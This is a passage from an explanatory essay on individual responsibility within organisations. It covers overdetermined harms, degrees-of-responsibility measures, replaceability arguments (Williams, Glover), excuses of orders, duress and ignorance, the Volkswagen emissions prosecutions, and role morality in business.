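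Thompson therefore widens his test for causes. He normally counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Following the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, he also counts an act that would have been necessary if no other sufficient act had been present. The technician's entry passes this wider test because the death would have depended on it if the colleague had not been there, and each assassin's act passes for the same reason.

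The three signatures are harder for Thompson's test to handle. No single signature is enough to release the batch, so there is no other sufficient act to set aside. If we set aside both of the other signatures, the remaining one isn't enough. We get the right answer only if we set aside exactly one of them, and the test gives no reason to do that.

### Ten attackers where nine would do

Ludwig uses the term "Absolution Principle" for the claim that a member of a group is not at all responsible for a harm if the group didn't need that member's contribution to bring it about. His test case, Overdetermined Blows, is the same as Equal Blows except that the blows of any nine of the ten men would have killed the victim. Under the principle, none of the ten is responsible. If they had hit him less, so that it took all ten to kill him, all of them would have been responsible.

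Ludwig rejects the explanation that each man is responsible because he would have struck even if his blows had been necessary. Even if each man had resolved to join in only when the others could manage without him, we would still hold all of them responsible.

He offers three other explanations and thinks that any one of them would be enough to defeat the principle.

**Each attacker's blows are a necessary part of a sufficient set.** The blows of any nine of the ten attackers are enough to kill the victim, but those of any eight are not. So every attacker belongs to a group of nine whose blows would not have been enough without his. Ludwig takes this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who identified causes with conditions of this kind. It also gives the right answer about the signatures, since each signer belongs to a pair that could release the batch only if both signed. But as a general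 test of causation, it would count too many things as causes. If someone poisons the victim and the gang kills him before the poison takes effect, the poison was sufficient for his death but didn't cause it.

In Ludwig's view, each attacker intends that the gang as a whole do more than enough to kill, which puts him in the same position as Two-Gun Pete. Pete kills people by firing two guns at once, shooting them through both eyes. One bullet would have been enough, but nobody would excuse Pete because he fired two.

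A defender of the Absolution Principle can reply that Pete controls both guns, so he could have spared his victim, whereas no single attacker could have. Ludwig can answer that each attacker relies on the others as Pete relies on his second gun. That answer is convincing for a gang with a common plan, but less so for employees in separate departments who have never discussed what they are doing.

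Suppose ten men suffocate someone by standing on his chest, when the weight of four would have been enough. The victim dies from the combined force of all ten. If one man had stepped off, the victim would still have died, but from a different, smaller force. Each man is therefore a necessary part of the actual cause.

This explanation lets almost anything count as part of the actual cause if we describe the cause precisely enough. A child who rests one finger on the victim's chest, for example, also changes the total force. Still, it is the most useful explanation for the technician's case, because it focuses on what happened rather than what might have happened. The batch passed because of the number she wrote, and her colleague's willingness to write the same number played no part.

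### Measuring how close someone came to making a difference

A middle position is that people whose acts were not needed are responsible, but less so. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) propose a way to calculate how much less. They count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some variation of what actually happened, with extra conditions to rule out acts that played no part. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to reach such a variation. If the person's act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

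If the valve maker's nine directors vote 5–4 to keep selling the valve despite the warnings, each of the five in the majority could have stopped sales by voting the other way, without any other vote changing. N is therefore 0, and each of the five has a degree of responsibility of 1. The four who voted against have a degree of 0.

If the vote is 9–0, no director could have stopped sales alone. Four others would have to switch sides, making it 5–4, before a given director's vote could change the outcome. So N is 4, and each director's degree of responsibility is 1/5. In a vote of 1001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

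An unscrupulous director could exploit this. If he expects to win a vote 5–4, he can cut his own responsibility from 1 to 1/5 by persuading the four doubters to vote with him.

Kaiserman thinks Chockler and Halpern commit the pie fallacy. On their measure, an assassin is less responsible when a second assassin's bullet would also have been enough to kill the victim, and fully responsible when it takes both bullets. Kaiserman holds the opposite in each case. He notes that Chockler and Halpern admit that responsibility can seem more spread out when a motion passes 100–99 than when it passes 1–0, although their measure gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both votes. He suspects that their judgments about voting come from thinking that each person is less responsible because others are responsible too.

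That may explain the measure's appeal, but the measure doesn't divide up a fixed total. The degrees of responsibility of the five winning directors in the 5–4 vote add up to 5, while those of the nine unanimous directors add up to 1.8. A better objection is that the measure reflects how close someone came to making a difference, which may not be what we want to know when we ask how responsible she is.

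The measure can also give different results when a replacement is waiting. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy is the only cause, yet they give her a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw only if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw.

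We could instead imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives without any change to the facts about Billy, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. But this requires us to imagine a perfectly aimed rock missing for no reason. As Halpern says in a later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy's degree depends on which possibilities the model allows. Likewise, the technician's degree is 1 if the model allows her willing colleague to fail to act, and 1/2 if it doesn't. The formula therefore can't settle whether replaceability matters, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

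Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for judging people morally. Their separate measure of blame accounts for what a person knew or should have known. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

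That is very little blame for someone who agreed to help shoot a prisoner. Ludwig considers the reverse arrangement, in which one member of the squad gets a blank so that each can hope he didn't kill anyone. He thinks they are all responsible for the death, including the man with the blank. This is hard to reconcile with his view that everyone responsible must have contributed something, and it is much easier to believe that they are all equally to blame.

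### Whether George should take the job

People also say "someone else will do it" when deciding what to do, and it seems much more relevant then. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

In the shortened version published as *Against Utilitarianism*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but his health is poor and he can't find work. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objection and will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

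Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, would tell George to accept. If he does, the research will go more slowly and his family will be better off than if he refuses. He may wish the laboratory didn't exist, but refusing won't close it. Other consequentialists, who also judge acts by their results, can reason in the same way.

So replaceability may help to *justify* taking the job, but it doesn't follow that George would have no responsibility for the weapons he helped to make. He would be like the operator who scalded a colleague by venting steam to stop the boiler exploding. The operator was responsible for the scalds but did nothing wrong.

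### What a refusal can change

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended a consequentialist approach in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He begins with a scientist who, as George might, defends his work by saying that someone else would do it if he refused. Glover notes that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same, since there is always somebody willing to do those jobs. Most of us don't take the defence seriously in such cases, but Glover thinks it is hard to answer if consequences are what matter.

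Glover first responds to people who say that their act makes too small a difference to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they begin to have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers again lose everything, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. Glover thinks we should count each bandit as causing a hundredth of the harm to each villager, not zero. Over a hundred villagers, that adds up to one whole lunch, the same as before.

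This reasoning applies to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution, but not to elections, where a candidate either wins or loses and a surplus vote changes nothing. Releasing a batch of valves is more like an election, because if two signatures are enough, a third has no effect.

Glover also does not think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how we describe "that". If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if they did so only when an equally able replacement would otherwise take the job, the result might be no worse than if they all refused.

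He puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns the job down might do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle can make the work slightly less respectable and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive his colleagues every day, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

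Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small party that wins a few more votes may look worth voting for next time. One refusal might encourage another in the same way.

Williams gives much less weight to side effects. He thinks they are usually very uncertain, and that people accept some far-fetched claims about them only because the claims lead to a respectable answer. George isn't prominent enough to set an example, and his rivals have probably made up their minds already.

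Glover concedes that side effects won't always give the scientist enough reason to refuse the job. They may even favour accepting it if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has little chance of finding other work. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, explains that on Glover's view, taking the job isn't wrong if it would truly make no difference.

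### Integrity

Williams objects that this way of deciding leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what *we* do, rather than for what other people do. Consequentialists hold George responsible for the worse outcome if he knowingly lets it happen, which Williams calls negative responsibility.

Williams explains what is wrong with it through a second case. A captain is about to have a soldier called Pedro shoot twenty captives, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim will shoot the other one. If Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams allows that Jim might in some sense be responsible for what follows a refusal. But Jim wouldn't *make* Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Similarly, if George refuses, the other chemist still decides for himself whether to develop weapons.

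Williams's objection concerns integrity, by which he means something like wholeness, the ability to act from one's own commitments. He objects that utilitarians expect George to set aside a conviction at the centre of his life whenever the total comes out against it, as though it were just one more preference to add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), this is not an argument that George must refuse. Williams even supposes that the utilitarian answer is right in Jim's case.

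Glover replies that when someone insists on keeping their own hands clean, other people often suffer for it. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen more people die. Glover suggests that we are drawn to refusal partly because we confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he should have.

The distinction is a good one, but it also applies to credit. If George takes the job for the salary, without considering the more zealous chemist, he may have done what a consequentialist would recommend, but he deserves no credit for it.

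### The technician and her colleague

The technician's case for going along is much weaker than George's. George would slow the research by taking the job. The technician's colleague would have written the same false number, so she protected nobody by writing it first. At best she avoided trouble with the engineer. If she learned only afterwards that her colleague would have done it, she can't claim that as her reason.

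Her colleague's willingness to do the same shouldn't reduce her responsibility for the death. She wrote the number, the batch passed because of it, and he did nothing. We might think less of him for what he would have done, but he isn't responsible for this death. Whether she *felt* less responsible because she was replaceable is a separate, psychological question.

Her replaceability could matter before she acts, but only if she is right about it. If there is a 90 percent chance that her colleague would comply, her refusal has a one in ten chance of preventing the false pass, which is a good reason to refuse when lives are at risk. If the engineer could then ask two more people, each equally likely to comply and deciding independently, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

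They probably wouldn't decide independently, though. Refusing is easier after hearing that somebody else has refused, and the engineer would have to repeat his request to people who might report him. The technician also has a motive to overestimate how willing her colleagues are.

Even if her refusal would certainly change nothing, she would still have a duty not to deceive the people who rely on the test. A strict consequentialist may say that this duty lapses when the deception will happen anyway. Most people would not accept that argument from a safety tester, and rejecting it doesn't require a deep conviction like George's.

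Technicians can also make one another replaceable by assuming that they are. If three technicians would each fake the result only because they believe the other two would, each is right that refusing alone would achieve nothing. If they had talked first, all three might have refused.

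## When orders, pressure or ignorance excuse an employee

The technician has a better defence if she says the engineer made her do it, and the clerk has a better one still if she says she didn't know what she was shipping. The self-employed tester could use the same excuses if a customer threatened him or a supplier lied to him. They come up more often in companies because companies put some people in charge of others, pay wages that people depend on and keep information in separate departments.

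Orders, pressure or ignorance excuse an employee only if she acted less than freely or couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm. An order alone isn't enough, because she may have known exactly what following it would lead to and been able to refuse easily.

### Superior orders

The best-known rule about orders comes from the trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg after the Second World War. Under Article 8 of the tribunal's charter, a defendant who had followed orders was still responsible, though the judges could reduce his punishment. In their 1946 judgment, the judges added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission combined these ideas in its fourth Nuremberg principle, under which a superior's order doesn't relieve a person of responsibility under international law, provided he in fact had a moral choice.

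The moral choice condition is vague. Read strictly, it would hardly excuse anyone, because even a soldier whose officer will shoot him for disobeying can choose to be shot. It makes more sense to say that a person lacks a moral choice whenever the only alternative is a sacrifice that nobody could fairly demand. On that reading, the threat rather than the order excuses the soldier, since a bandit with no authority over him could give him the same excuse by making the same threat.

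Orders can also mislead people, and the excuse for following them may rest mainly on ignorance. Under the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime on orders can escape responsibility if he was legally obliged to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful.

These rules don't apply to a valve factory, but an employee usually has a weaker excuse than a soldier. A soldier can go to prison for disobeying and often has to act fast on little information. The engineer could at worst get the technician fired, and she had just measured the valve herself. She needed no special knowledge to see that he was telling her to lie.

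Obedience experiments suggest that people find it surprisingly hard to refuse someone in authority, which may be a reason to judge an employee less harshly for following orders. Some philosophers also think an order can give an employee reason to set her own judgment aside, but that would make obeying right, not merely excusable.

The clerk was presumably following orders too, but she doesn't need that excuse because she didn't know about the fault. If she had known, following orders wouldn't have excused her. The director can't claim he was following orders unless somebody above him told him to ignore the warnings.

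### When the superior is fully responsible

People often say that when a superior forces a subordinate to do something, the responsibility shifts to the superior. Kaiserman tests this idea with three cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and B switches it onto another track, where it kills one person, V. In the second, A wants V dead and sends the trolley towards the ten people, knowing that B will switch it. In the third, A hypnotises B and makes him switch the trolley, though he would have done so anyway.

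Many people would say that B isn't responsible for V's death in the second case, because A coerced him. Kaiserman points out that in both of the first two cases, B acts because ten people will die if he does nothing. Who set the trolley going doesn't affect his decision. So if he isn't responsible in the second case, he isn't responsible in the first either, where there is nobody else for his responsibility to shift to.

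Kaiserman concludes that B is responsible in both cases, though he may well deserve praise for saving the ten. A is fully responsible in the second case, but that doesn't make her the only one. B might be less responsible than she is, because she intended V's death and he only foresaw it. (Ludwig, who thinks that foreseeing a death makes a person just as responsible as intending it, would reject even this difference.)

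The hypnotised B isn't responsible, because he wasn't responding to any reason when he moved the switch. It makes no difference that he would have done the same thing freely.

Kaiserman also allows for cases in between. B might be only moderately ethical and only moderately suggestible, so that it takes both the ten lives and the hypnosis to make him act. He would then be partly responsible, to the degree that his reason for acting contributed. Real threats can be hard to classify because we may not have enough evidence to tell what happened. If A threatens B with some misfortune unless he kills V, B might think it over and give in, or be so overwhelmed that he acts on impulse.

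The engineer's instruction was much more like sending the trolley than hypnosis. It gave the technician a reason to fake the result, because refusing would annoy him and might get her fired. If she acted for that reason, she is responsible for what followed, no matter how responsible he is. But her reason was much worse than B's, because B sacrificed one life to save ten, while she helped to meet a deadline.

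### When the subordinate acted freely

The engineer might try the same argument in reverse, saying that he never touched the test log and that the technician was an adult who could have said no.

The law has long held people less responsible when somebody else's act comes between theirs and the harm. In Kaiserman's bomb case, a passer-by relights A's failed fuse, and A seems less responsible for the explosion. But A would seem less responsible even if lightning had relit the fuse, so the passer-by's responsibility can't be what reduces A's. Kaiserman's explanation is that something abnormal had to happen after A's act.

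Other people's choices don't always count as abnormal. Kaiserman mentions a passenger who fears for his life, jumps from an out-of-control car and breaks his leg. The reckless driver is fully responsible for the injury, even though the passenger chose to jump, because the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

The engineer would be in the driver's position if he had made a threat so serious that the technician couldn't reasonably refuse. If he had only grumbled about the deadline and she had offered to change the number, she would be more like the passer-by with the bomb. Most real instructions fall between the two.

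It would be perverse, though, if a manager could excuse himself by hiring timid people, getting rid of the awkward ones and then pointing out that his staff were free to refuse. He has made their obedience normal in the sense of usual, even if not in the sense of permitted, and he is relying on it. Even if Kaiserman's account gives no definite answer about how much the manager contributed, it is hard to see why he should deserve less blame.

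### When a threat of dismissal is duress

English courts, and most American ones, accept duress as a defence to a crime only when someone has threatened death or serious injury, so an employee's fear of losing a job isn't enough. English courts don't accept duress as a defence to murder even when the threat is that serious.

Moral excuses may be broader than legal ones. Silver and Garofalo think that the threat "Do X or else you're fired" may be duress that excuses an employee. They add that this excuse may often apply, because many employers dominate their workers and forced labour exists in rich countries as well as poor ones.

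One attractive view is that excuses are a matter of fairness, so we shouldn't blame someone if we would hope not to be blamed in her place. This suggests comparing what the employee stood to lose with what she did to other people. Imagine a warehouse worker who will have to leave the country if he loses his job. Most of us would excuse him for backdating a delivery note by a day on his supervisor's orders. Few of us would completely excuse him for obeying an order to falsify a record that people's lives depend on, even though the threat to him is the same.

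Pressure excuses an employee less when she has good alternatives. A technician with savings and another job offer has little excuse for faking a safety test. One who supports a sick child in a town with a single large employer has a stronger excuse, but she still seems to deserve some blame if the faked test leads to a customer's death. In serious cases, the threat of dismissal is usually only a partial excuse.

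She may also have had options besides obeying or resigning. She could have asked the engineer to put his instruction in writing, repeated the test in front of a colleague, left the result blank or told the manager. Any of these might have got her into trouble, but an employee who didn't consider them can't easily say she was forced.

Duress can also stop being an excuse as time passes. If the technician panicked and wrote the false number on Monday, and the batch shipped on Friday, she had four days to correct it. She may still have been under the engineer's threat, but by then she had had time to think, and she could have warned somebody without confronting him.

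None of this does much to excuse the clerk or the director. The clerk shipped what looked like a normal batch, so nobody had to threaten her. The director may have feared losing his job if he stopped sales, but directors can usually survive that better than technicians can, and he was putting more people at risk.

### "I had no choice"

Thompson says that we shouldn't take officials literally when they say they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose their range of options. Aristotle's example is a sea captain in a storm who must either throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we can ask whether he made the right one.

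On this reading, an official with only bad options is still responsible for what he does, but anyone who blames or praises him has to say what he could realistically have done instead. In Thompson's example, American regulators may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they could still have made the companies increase their spending on safety to match.

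The manager at the valve maker might say that the customer had set the delivery date, but he could have asked for more testers or told the customer that part of the order would be late. The director had the most options, including stopping sales until someone had investigated the warnings.

This interpretation of the excuse fits senior employees, who nearly always have a third option, but it can be too hard on junior ones. A trainee with her engineer standing over her may have only two options, and one of them may require a greater sacrifice than we could fairly ask of her.

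### Whether competition is an excuse

Businesspeople sometimes say that the market forced them to act as they did. In 2015, Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, answered questions in the Irish parliament about the bank's lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have taken the customers within a week. This resembles the technician's point that someone else could have signed in her place, but it also concerns the business the bank would have lost by holding back.

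Silver and Garofalo derive an excuse of this sort, with two conditions, from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In Hobbes's "state of nature", people have no common authority to settle their disputes and protect them from one another. Someone who follows moral rules when nobody else can be relied on to do so may become prey.

- The person has no assurance that others will follow the rules that protect her from them.
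- She has to break a rule to protect her vital interests, meaning roughly what she needs for a life worth living.

Unlike duress, the excuse doesn't require an immediate threat. It applies if an employee's position is generally insecure, but it doesn't cover someone who breaks the rules just to get ahead.

Silver and Garofalo argue that most employees don't meet these conditions. The state protects employees from theft and violence, and may also offer unemployment benefits and retraining, so their vital interests can survive even if their company fails. Silver and Garofalo make an exception for people in very poor communities, where the state may not provide enough protection or support.

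Silver and Garofalo think a company might have a better claim to an excuse when doing the right thing would put it at a competitive disadvantage. But it could have this excuse only if it is an agent with vital interests of its own. That is controversial, and they take no position on whether companies are agents.

Even if a company did have the excuse, the people running it wouldn't automatically have it too. Silver and Garofalo criticise earlier writers for failing to separate a manager's own position from his firm's. One of those writers imagines a man who will lose his life's work unless he guides his firm into wrongdoing. Silver and Garofalo reply that this stretches the idea of a vital interest too far, but they accept that a manager in that situation might face a real conflict between his duty to the firm and his duty to everyone else.

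This view seems right about the director. If he ignored the warnings because a rival would have taken the contract, he was protecting the company's sales, not his own survival. The view also makes the technician's excuse depend partly on where she lives, because losing a job is a smaller threat in a country with generous unemployment benefits.

### What an employee should have known

A clerk who doesn't know that a batch is faulty is innocently ignorant if a careful person in her job wouldn't have found out. Ignorance is negligent when the person would have found out by taking proper care, and deliberate when they avoid finding out, often so that they can deny knowing later. Thompson accepts only innocent ignorance as an excuse.

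Someone who is negligently ignorant may still be less blameworthy than someone who knew. A hurried inspector who misses a crack has done less wrong than one who sees it and says nothing. Deliberate ignorance is harder to excuse. A director may insist that he would have acted on a safety report if he had read it, but he left it unopened so that he wouldn't have to act.

Thompson thinks the care we expect of people in large organisations should depend partly on how important the possible outcomes are, and on whether blaming people would deter others. The first is reasonable, since people who make safety valves should check more carefully than people who make doorstops. The second is odder, because deterring others is a reason to penalise someone but doesn't show that the person deserves blame.

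Thompson also says that failing to predict what a particular subordinate would do does not excuse an executive who should have known that faults of that kind were probable. For example, people with strong incentives to finish quickly are more likely to neglect safety, and any competent executive should expect this and take precautions.

So the director can't excuse himself by saying he had never heard of the technician, and the manager can't say he only set a date. If testing a batch normally takes five days and the manager allowed two, he should have expected somebody to cut corners.

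The test depends on how broadly we describe the kind of fault. Every executive knows that employees sometimes lie, so a broad enough description makes nearly everything predictable. It probably helps to ask what precaution the director could have taken. He can reasonably be blamed for not requiring retests of a few valves from each batch if that would have caught most false results, but not if the only effective precaution was to search every employee's desk.

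### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person couldn't have known better at the time, but only because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he hits someone, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink. Kaiserman gives the example of a doctor who skips a mandatory training session on the dangers of a drug and later harms a patient with it. She couldn't have foreseen the harm when she gave the drug, but she could have foreseen that missing the session might lead to something like it.

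Philosophers call this *tracing*. Kaiserman suggests applying it to badly run organisations, where people often can't see a disaster coming because of poor communication or missing procedures. Some of them may be responsible for having let the organisation get that way. Thompson likewise holds that officials who had the authority and knowledge to fix a flawed organisation, but didn't, can be responsible for the resulting harm.

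If a director told his staff two years ago to stop sending him test failures, he can't now use his ignorance of them as an excuse, because he chose not to be told. A clerk who never sees test results because of a system she didn't design made no such choice, so her ignorance can excuse her.

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen the risk when she made that choice. This is difficult to apply to bad habits, because they are often harmless when people pick them up.

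### The railway controller

In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) imagines a railwayman, J, who schedules trains and monitors their drivers. Early in his career, J was mildly curious about whether his trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig-iron or cattle. His superiors told him firmly to attend to his own job, and he got used to not noticing. Years later, he still didn't notice when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When people question him afterwards, he sincerely answers that he didn't know. "It was not for someone in my position to know", he says, adding that he did his duty.

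MacIntyre agrees that a job can sometimes require a person to ignore certain facts. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if that candidate is the most arrogant and winning will make him worse. But if a lost property clerk returns a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid, the clerk is responsible for the likely harm, even though returning property is his job. The clerk may also be responsible if he didn't know about the paranoia but should have found out. A responsible person has to be able to tell these two kinds of case apart.

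J had learned from his teachers, his superiors and nearly everyone else that doing an assigned job was all anyone could ask of him. To condemn him, we have to hold him responsible for never questioning this. MacIntyre thinks his defence fails, provided that J had the full powers of a moral agent.

According to MacIntyre, people can be moral agents only if they see themselves as more than the roles they occupy, have reason to trust their own judgment, and regard themselves as accountable for that judgment. To develop that trust, they need relatives, friends or co-workers who will question their reasoning. A society that left no room for such conversations could threaten its members' ability to act as moral agents.

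J's ignorance is hard to trace to a culpable choice. As a young man, he couldn't have foreseen that ignoring pig-iron would lead him to ignore people on their way to be murdered. But he kept up the habit every day for years, including years when he had far more reason to ask. He had also been curious once, and his superiors had to tell him to stop, which suggests he was capable of wondering.

An employee has a weaker claim to this excuse than J does, because a company is rarely anyone's whole society. The technician may work in a department where nobody questions an engineer, but the people she goes home to would be appalled to hear that she had faked a safety test.

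### The Volkswagen prosecutions

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to rigging millions of diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests. During a test, the software reduced the car's nitrogen oxide output, which was much higher on the road. Several of the people involved have since had to explain themselves in court, and their explanations resemble the technician's.

James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016. His lawyer said he was misguidedly loyal to his employer and was not the mastermind of the scheme. In August 2017, Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than the prosecutors had asked for.

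Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty over his part in the company's emissions cheating. He told the judge that Volkswagen had misused him. He said that when he met a Californian regulator in 2015 and concealed the cheating, he was following a script that his superiors and a company lawyer had approved. In December 2017, the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him $400,000.

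Because both men had pleaded guilty, they could use loyalty and instructions only to ask for a lighter punishment, much as defendants at Nuremberg could. Neither is much of a moral excuse. Loyalty may explain why Liang went along with the scheme, and it is a more sympathetic motive than greed, but it doesn't show that he couldn't have refused. The script would help Schmidt's case if he had believed it, because a press officer who reads out a false statement in good faith is in the same position as the clerk. But Schmidt knew that the cars were designed to cheat.

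The prison sentences don't show who was more to blame. Liang had been involved for far longer than Schmidt, but he had cooperated with the investigators, and his sentence was less than half as long.

In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers over the diesel emissions scandal. Jens Hadler, who led diesel engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, another former executive, received a suspended sentence of a year and three months, Fortune (2025) reported. An emissions specialist identified as Thorsten D. received a suspended sentence of a year and ten months, according to RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison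 Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal*.

The convicted men see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, according to *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, a November 2026 report in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time of the scandal, was originally a defendant in the same trial, but the court separated his case because of his health and has provisionally halted it because he is unfit to stand trial. He has denied any criminal responsibility.

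A man who calls himself a scapegoat may mean that he did nothing wrong, which would be a real defence. If he means that more powerful people have escaped punishment, he may have a fair complaint about the courts, but that doesn't change what he did.

Other cases are still going on. Prosecutors originally accused eleven people in the fourth large fraud case, but eight avoided trial by agreeing to pay money. The other three are accused of helping to develop the software or failing to step in. A fifth trial, of six former executives and employees, opened on November 24, 2026, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors say these six knew about the illegal software and breached their duty by not stopping the production and sale of more than nine million vehicles. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, and the defendants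 are presumed innocent unless convicted.

The accusation in the fifth trial resembles the one against the valve maker's director, who didn't order anyone to cheat but had warnings and the power to act on them. To convict the six defendants as charged, however, prosecutors have to show that the defendants knew of the wrongdoing.

### Executives who didn't know

American prosecutors sometimes don't have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, a year after finding similar problems in Philadelphia. When they returned to Baltimore in 1972, they found more evidence of rodents. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted and couldn't have done anything more constructive.

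In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld executive John Park's conviction under the federal food and drug law. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he intended it or knew about it. Lawyers now call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. An executive can still defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

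The doctrine leaves little room for ignorance as an excuse, but it fits Thompson's test better than it may seem. After the trouble in Philadelphia, Park had good reason to expect the same elsewhere and to doubt whether the subordinates he relied on could deal with it. The director at the valve maker had also received warnings, and would find it just as hard to say he was powerless.

The doctrine would be harder to defend as a judgment about blame if it were applied to an executive who had no warning. It might still be a sensible way to make executives careful, especially when the penalty is small, as it was for Park, who was fined $50 on each of five counts.

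## Can a job permit what would otherwise be wrong?

When the manager at the valve maker says that setting deadlines is a manager's job, he is justifying what he did rather than excusing it. If he is right, he did nothing wrong, so there is no blame to reduce.

Role morality is the view that holding a job or office changes what a person is morally permitted or required to do. Hardly anyone would reject it in this mild form. A lifeguard, for example, has to watch the water while everyone else on the beach can read. The dispute is over whether a job can permit someone to harm or deceive people in ways that would be wrong if she did so on her own behalf.

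Philosophers have mostly discussed this question with lawyers in mind. Luban and Wendel write in *Philosophical Legal Ethics* that modern theoretical work on legal ethics began in the 1970s, and that its first wave concentrated on conflicts between ordinary morality and the morality of the lawyer's role. Applbaum (2000) asks the same question about business, government and medicine in *Ethics for Adversaries*, and concludes that roles ordinarily can't make permissible what would otherwise be wrong.

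### Hired hands

Applbaum imagines two societies. In Badland, people care only about their own advantage, and they manipulate and deceive one another whenever it pays. One of them, for example, talks another into buying a worthless painting. In Roland, people do exactly the same things, but always as somebody else's trustee. The woman who sells the worthless painting there is getting the best price for a client, and she thinks it would be wrong not to. We would call the people of Badland vicious, but the people of Roland pride themselves on their virtue, even though their victims are no better off.

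Applbaum asks how a professional can have an obligation to do for a client what would be wrong if she did it for herself. He calls this the problem of hired hands.

One argument that a job can permit otherwise wrong acts is that employees have agreed to do their jobs, and people should keep their agreements. Applbaum replies that a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force, whether someone is paid to kill or to lie.

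This seems right, but promises still matter. Wasserman (1990) argues in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* that a lawyer who got a client to confide in her by promising to keep his secrets is obliged to keep them. A promise like this can settle a question when there are reasons on both sides. But it would bind a friend or a neighbour in much the same way, so it doesn't show that jobs have a morality of their own.

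In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argues that an executive is the agent of the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. In Friedman's view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money on a cause they didn't choose.

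That may be a good reason not to be generous with shareholders' money, but it isn't a reason to cheat customers. Owners can't give an agent a permission they don't have themselves. If the valve maker's shareholders may not sell a faulty valve as a sound one, they can't authorise the director to do it for them. Friedman himself says companies must follow the law and "ethical custom" and compete "without deception or fraud". He also calls the executive "a person in his own right", who may feel he has to refuse to work for certain companies.

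### Business as poker

Albert Carr was more permissive. In a 1968 Harvard Business Review article, he compared business with poker. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* (Lee, 2006) quotes the central passages, in which Carr says that nobody thinks worse of poker because players deceive one another about their strength and intentions, and that nobody should think worse of business because its standards differ from those of ordinary life. According to slides from Youngstown State University, he still expected people in business to avoid malicious lies and follow the letter of the law.

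The comparison works best for negotiations. If a company that wants to buy a factory says it can't go above $10 million, an experienced seller won't take that literally, and may be bluffing too. Like players in a game, both have chosen to take part and know how people usually behave.

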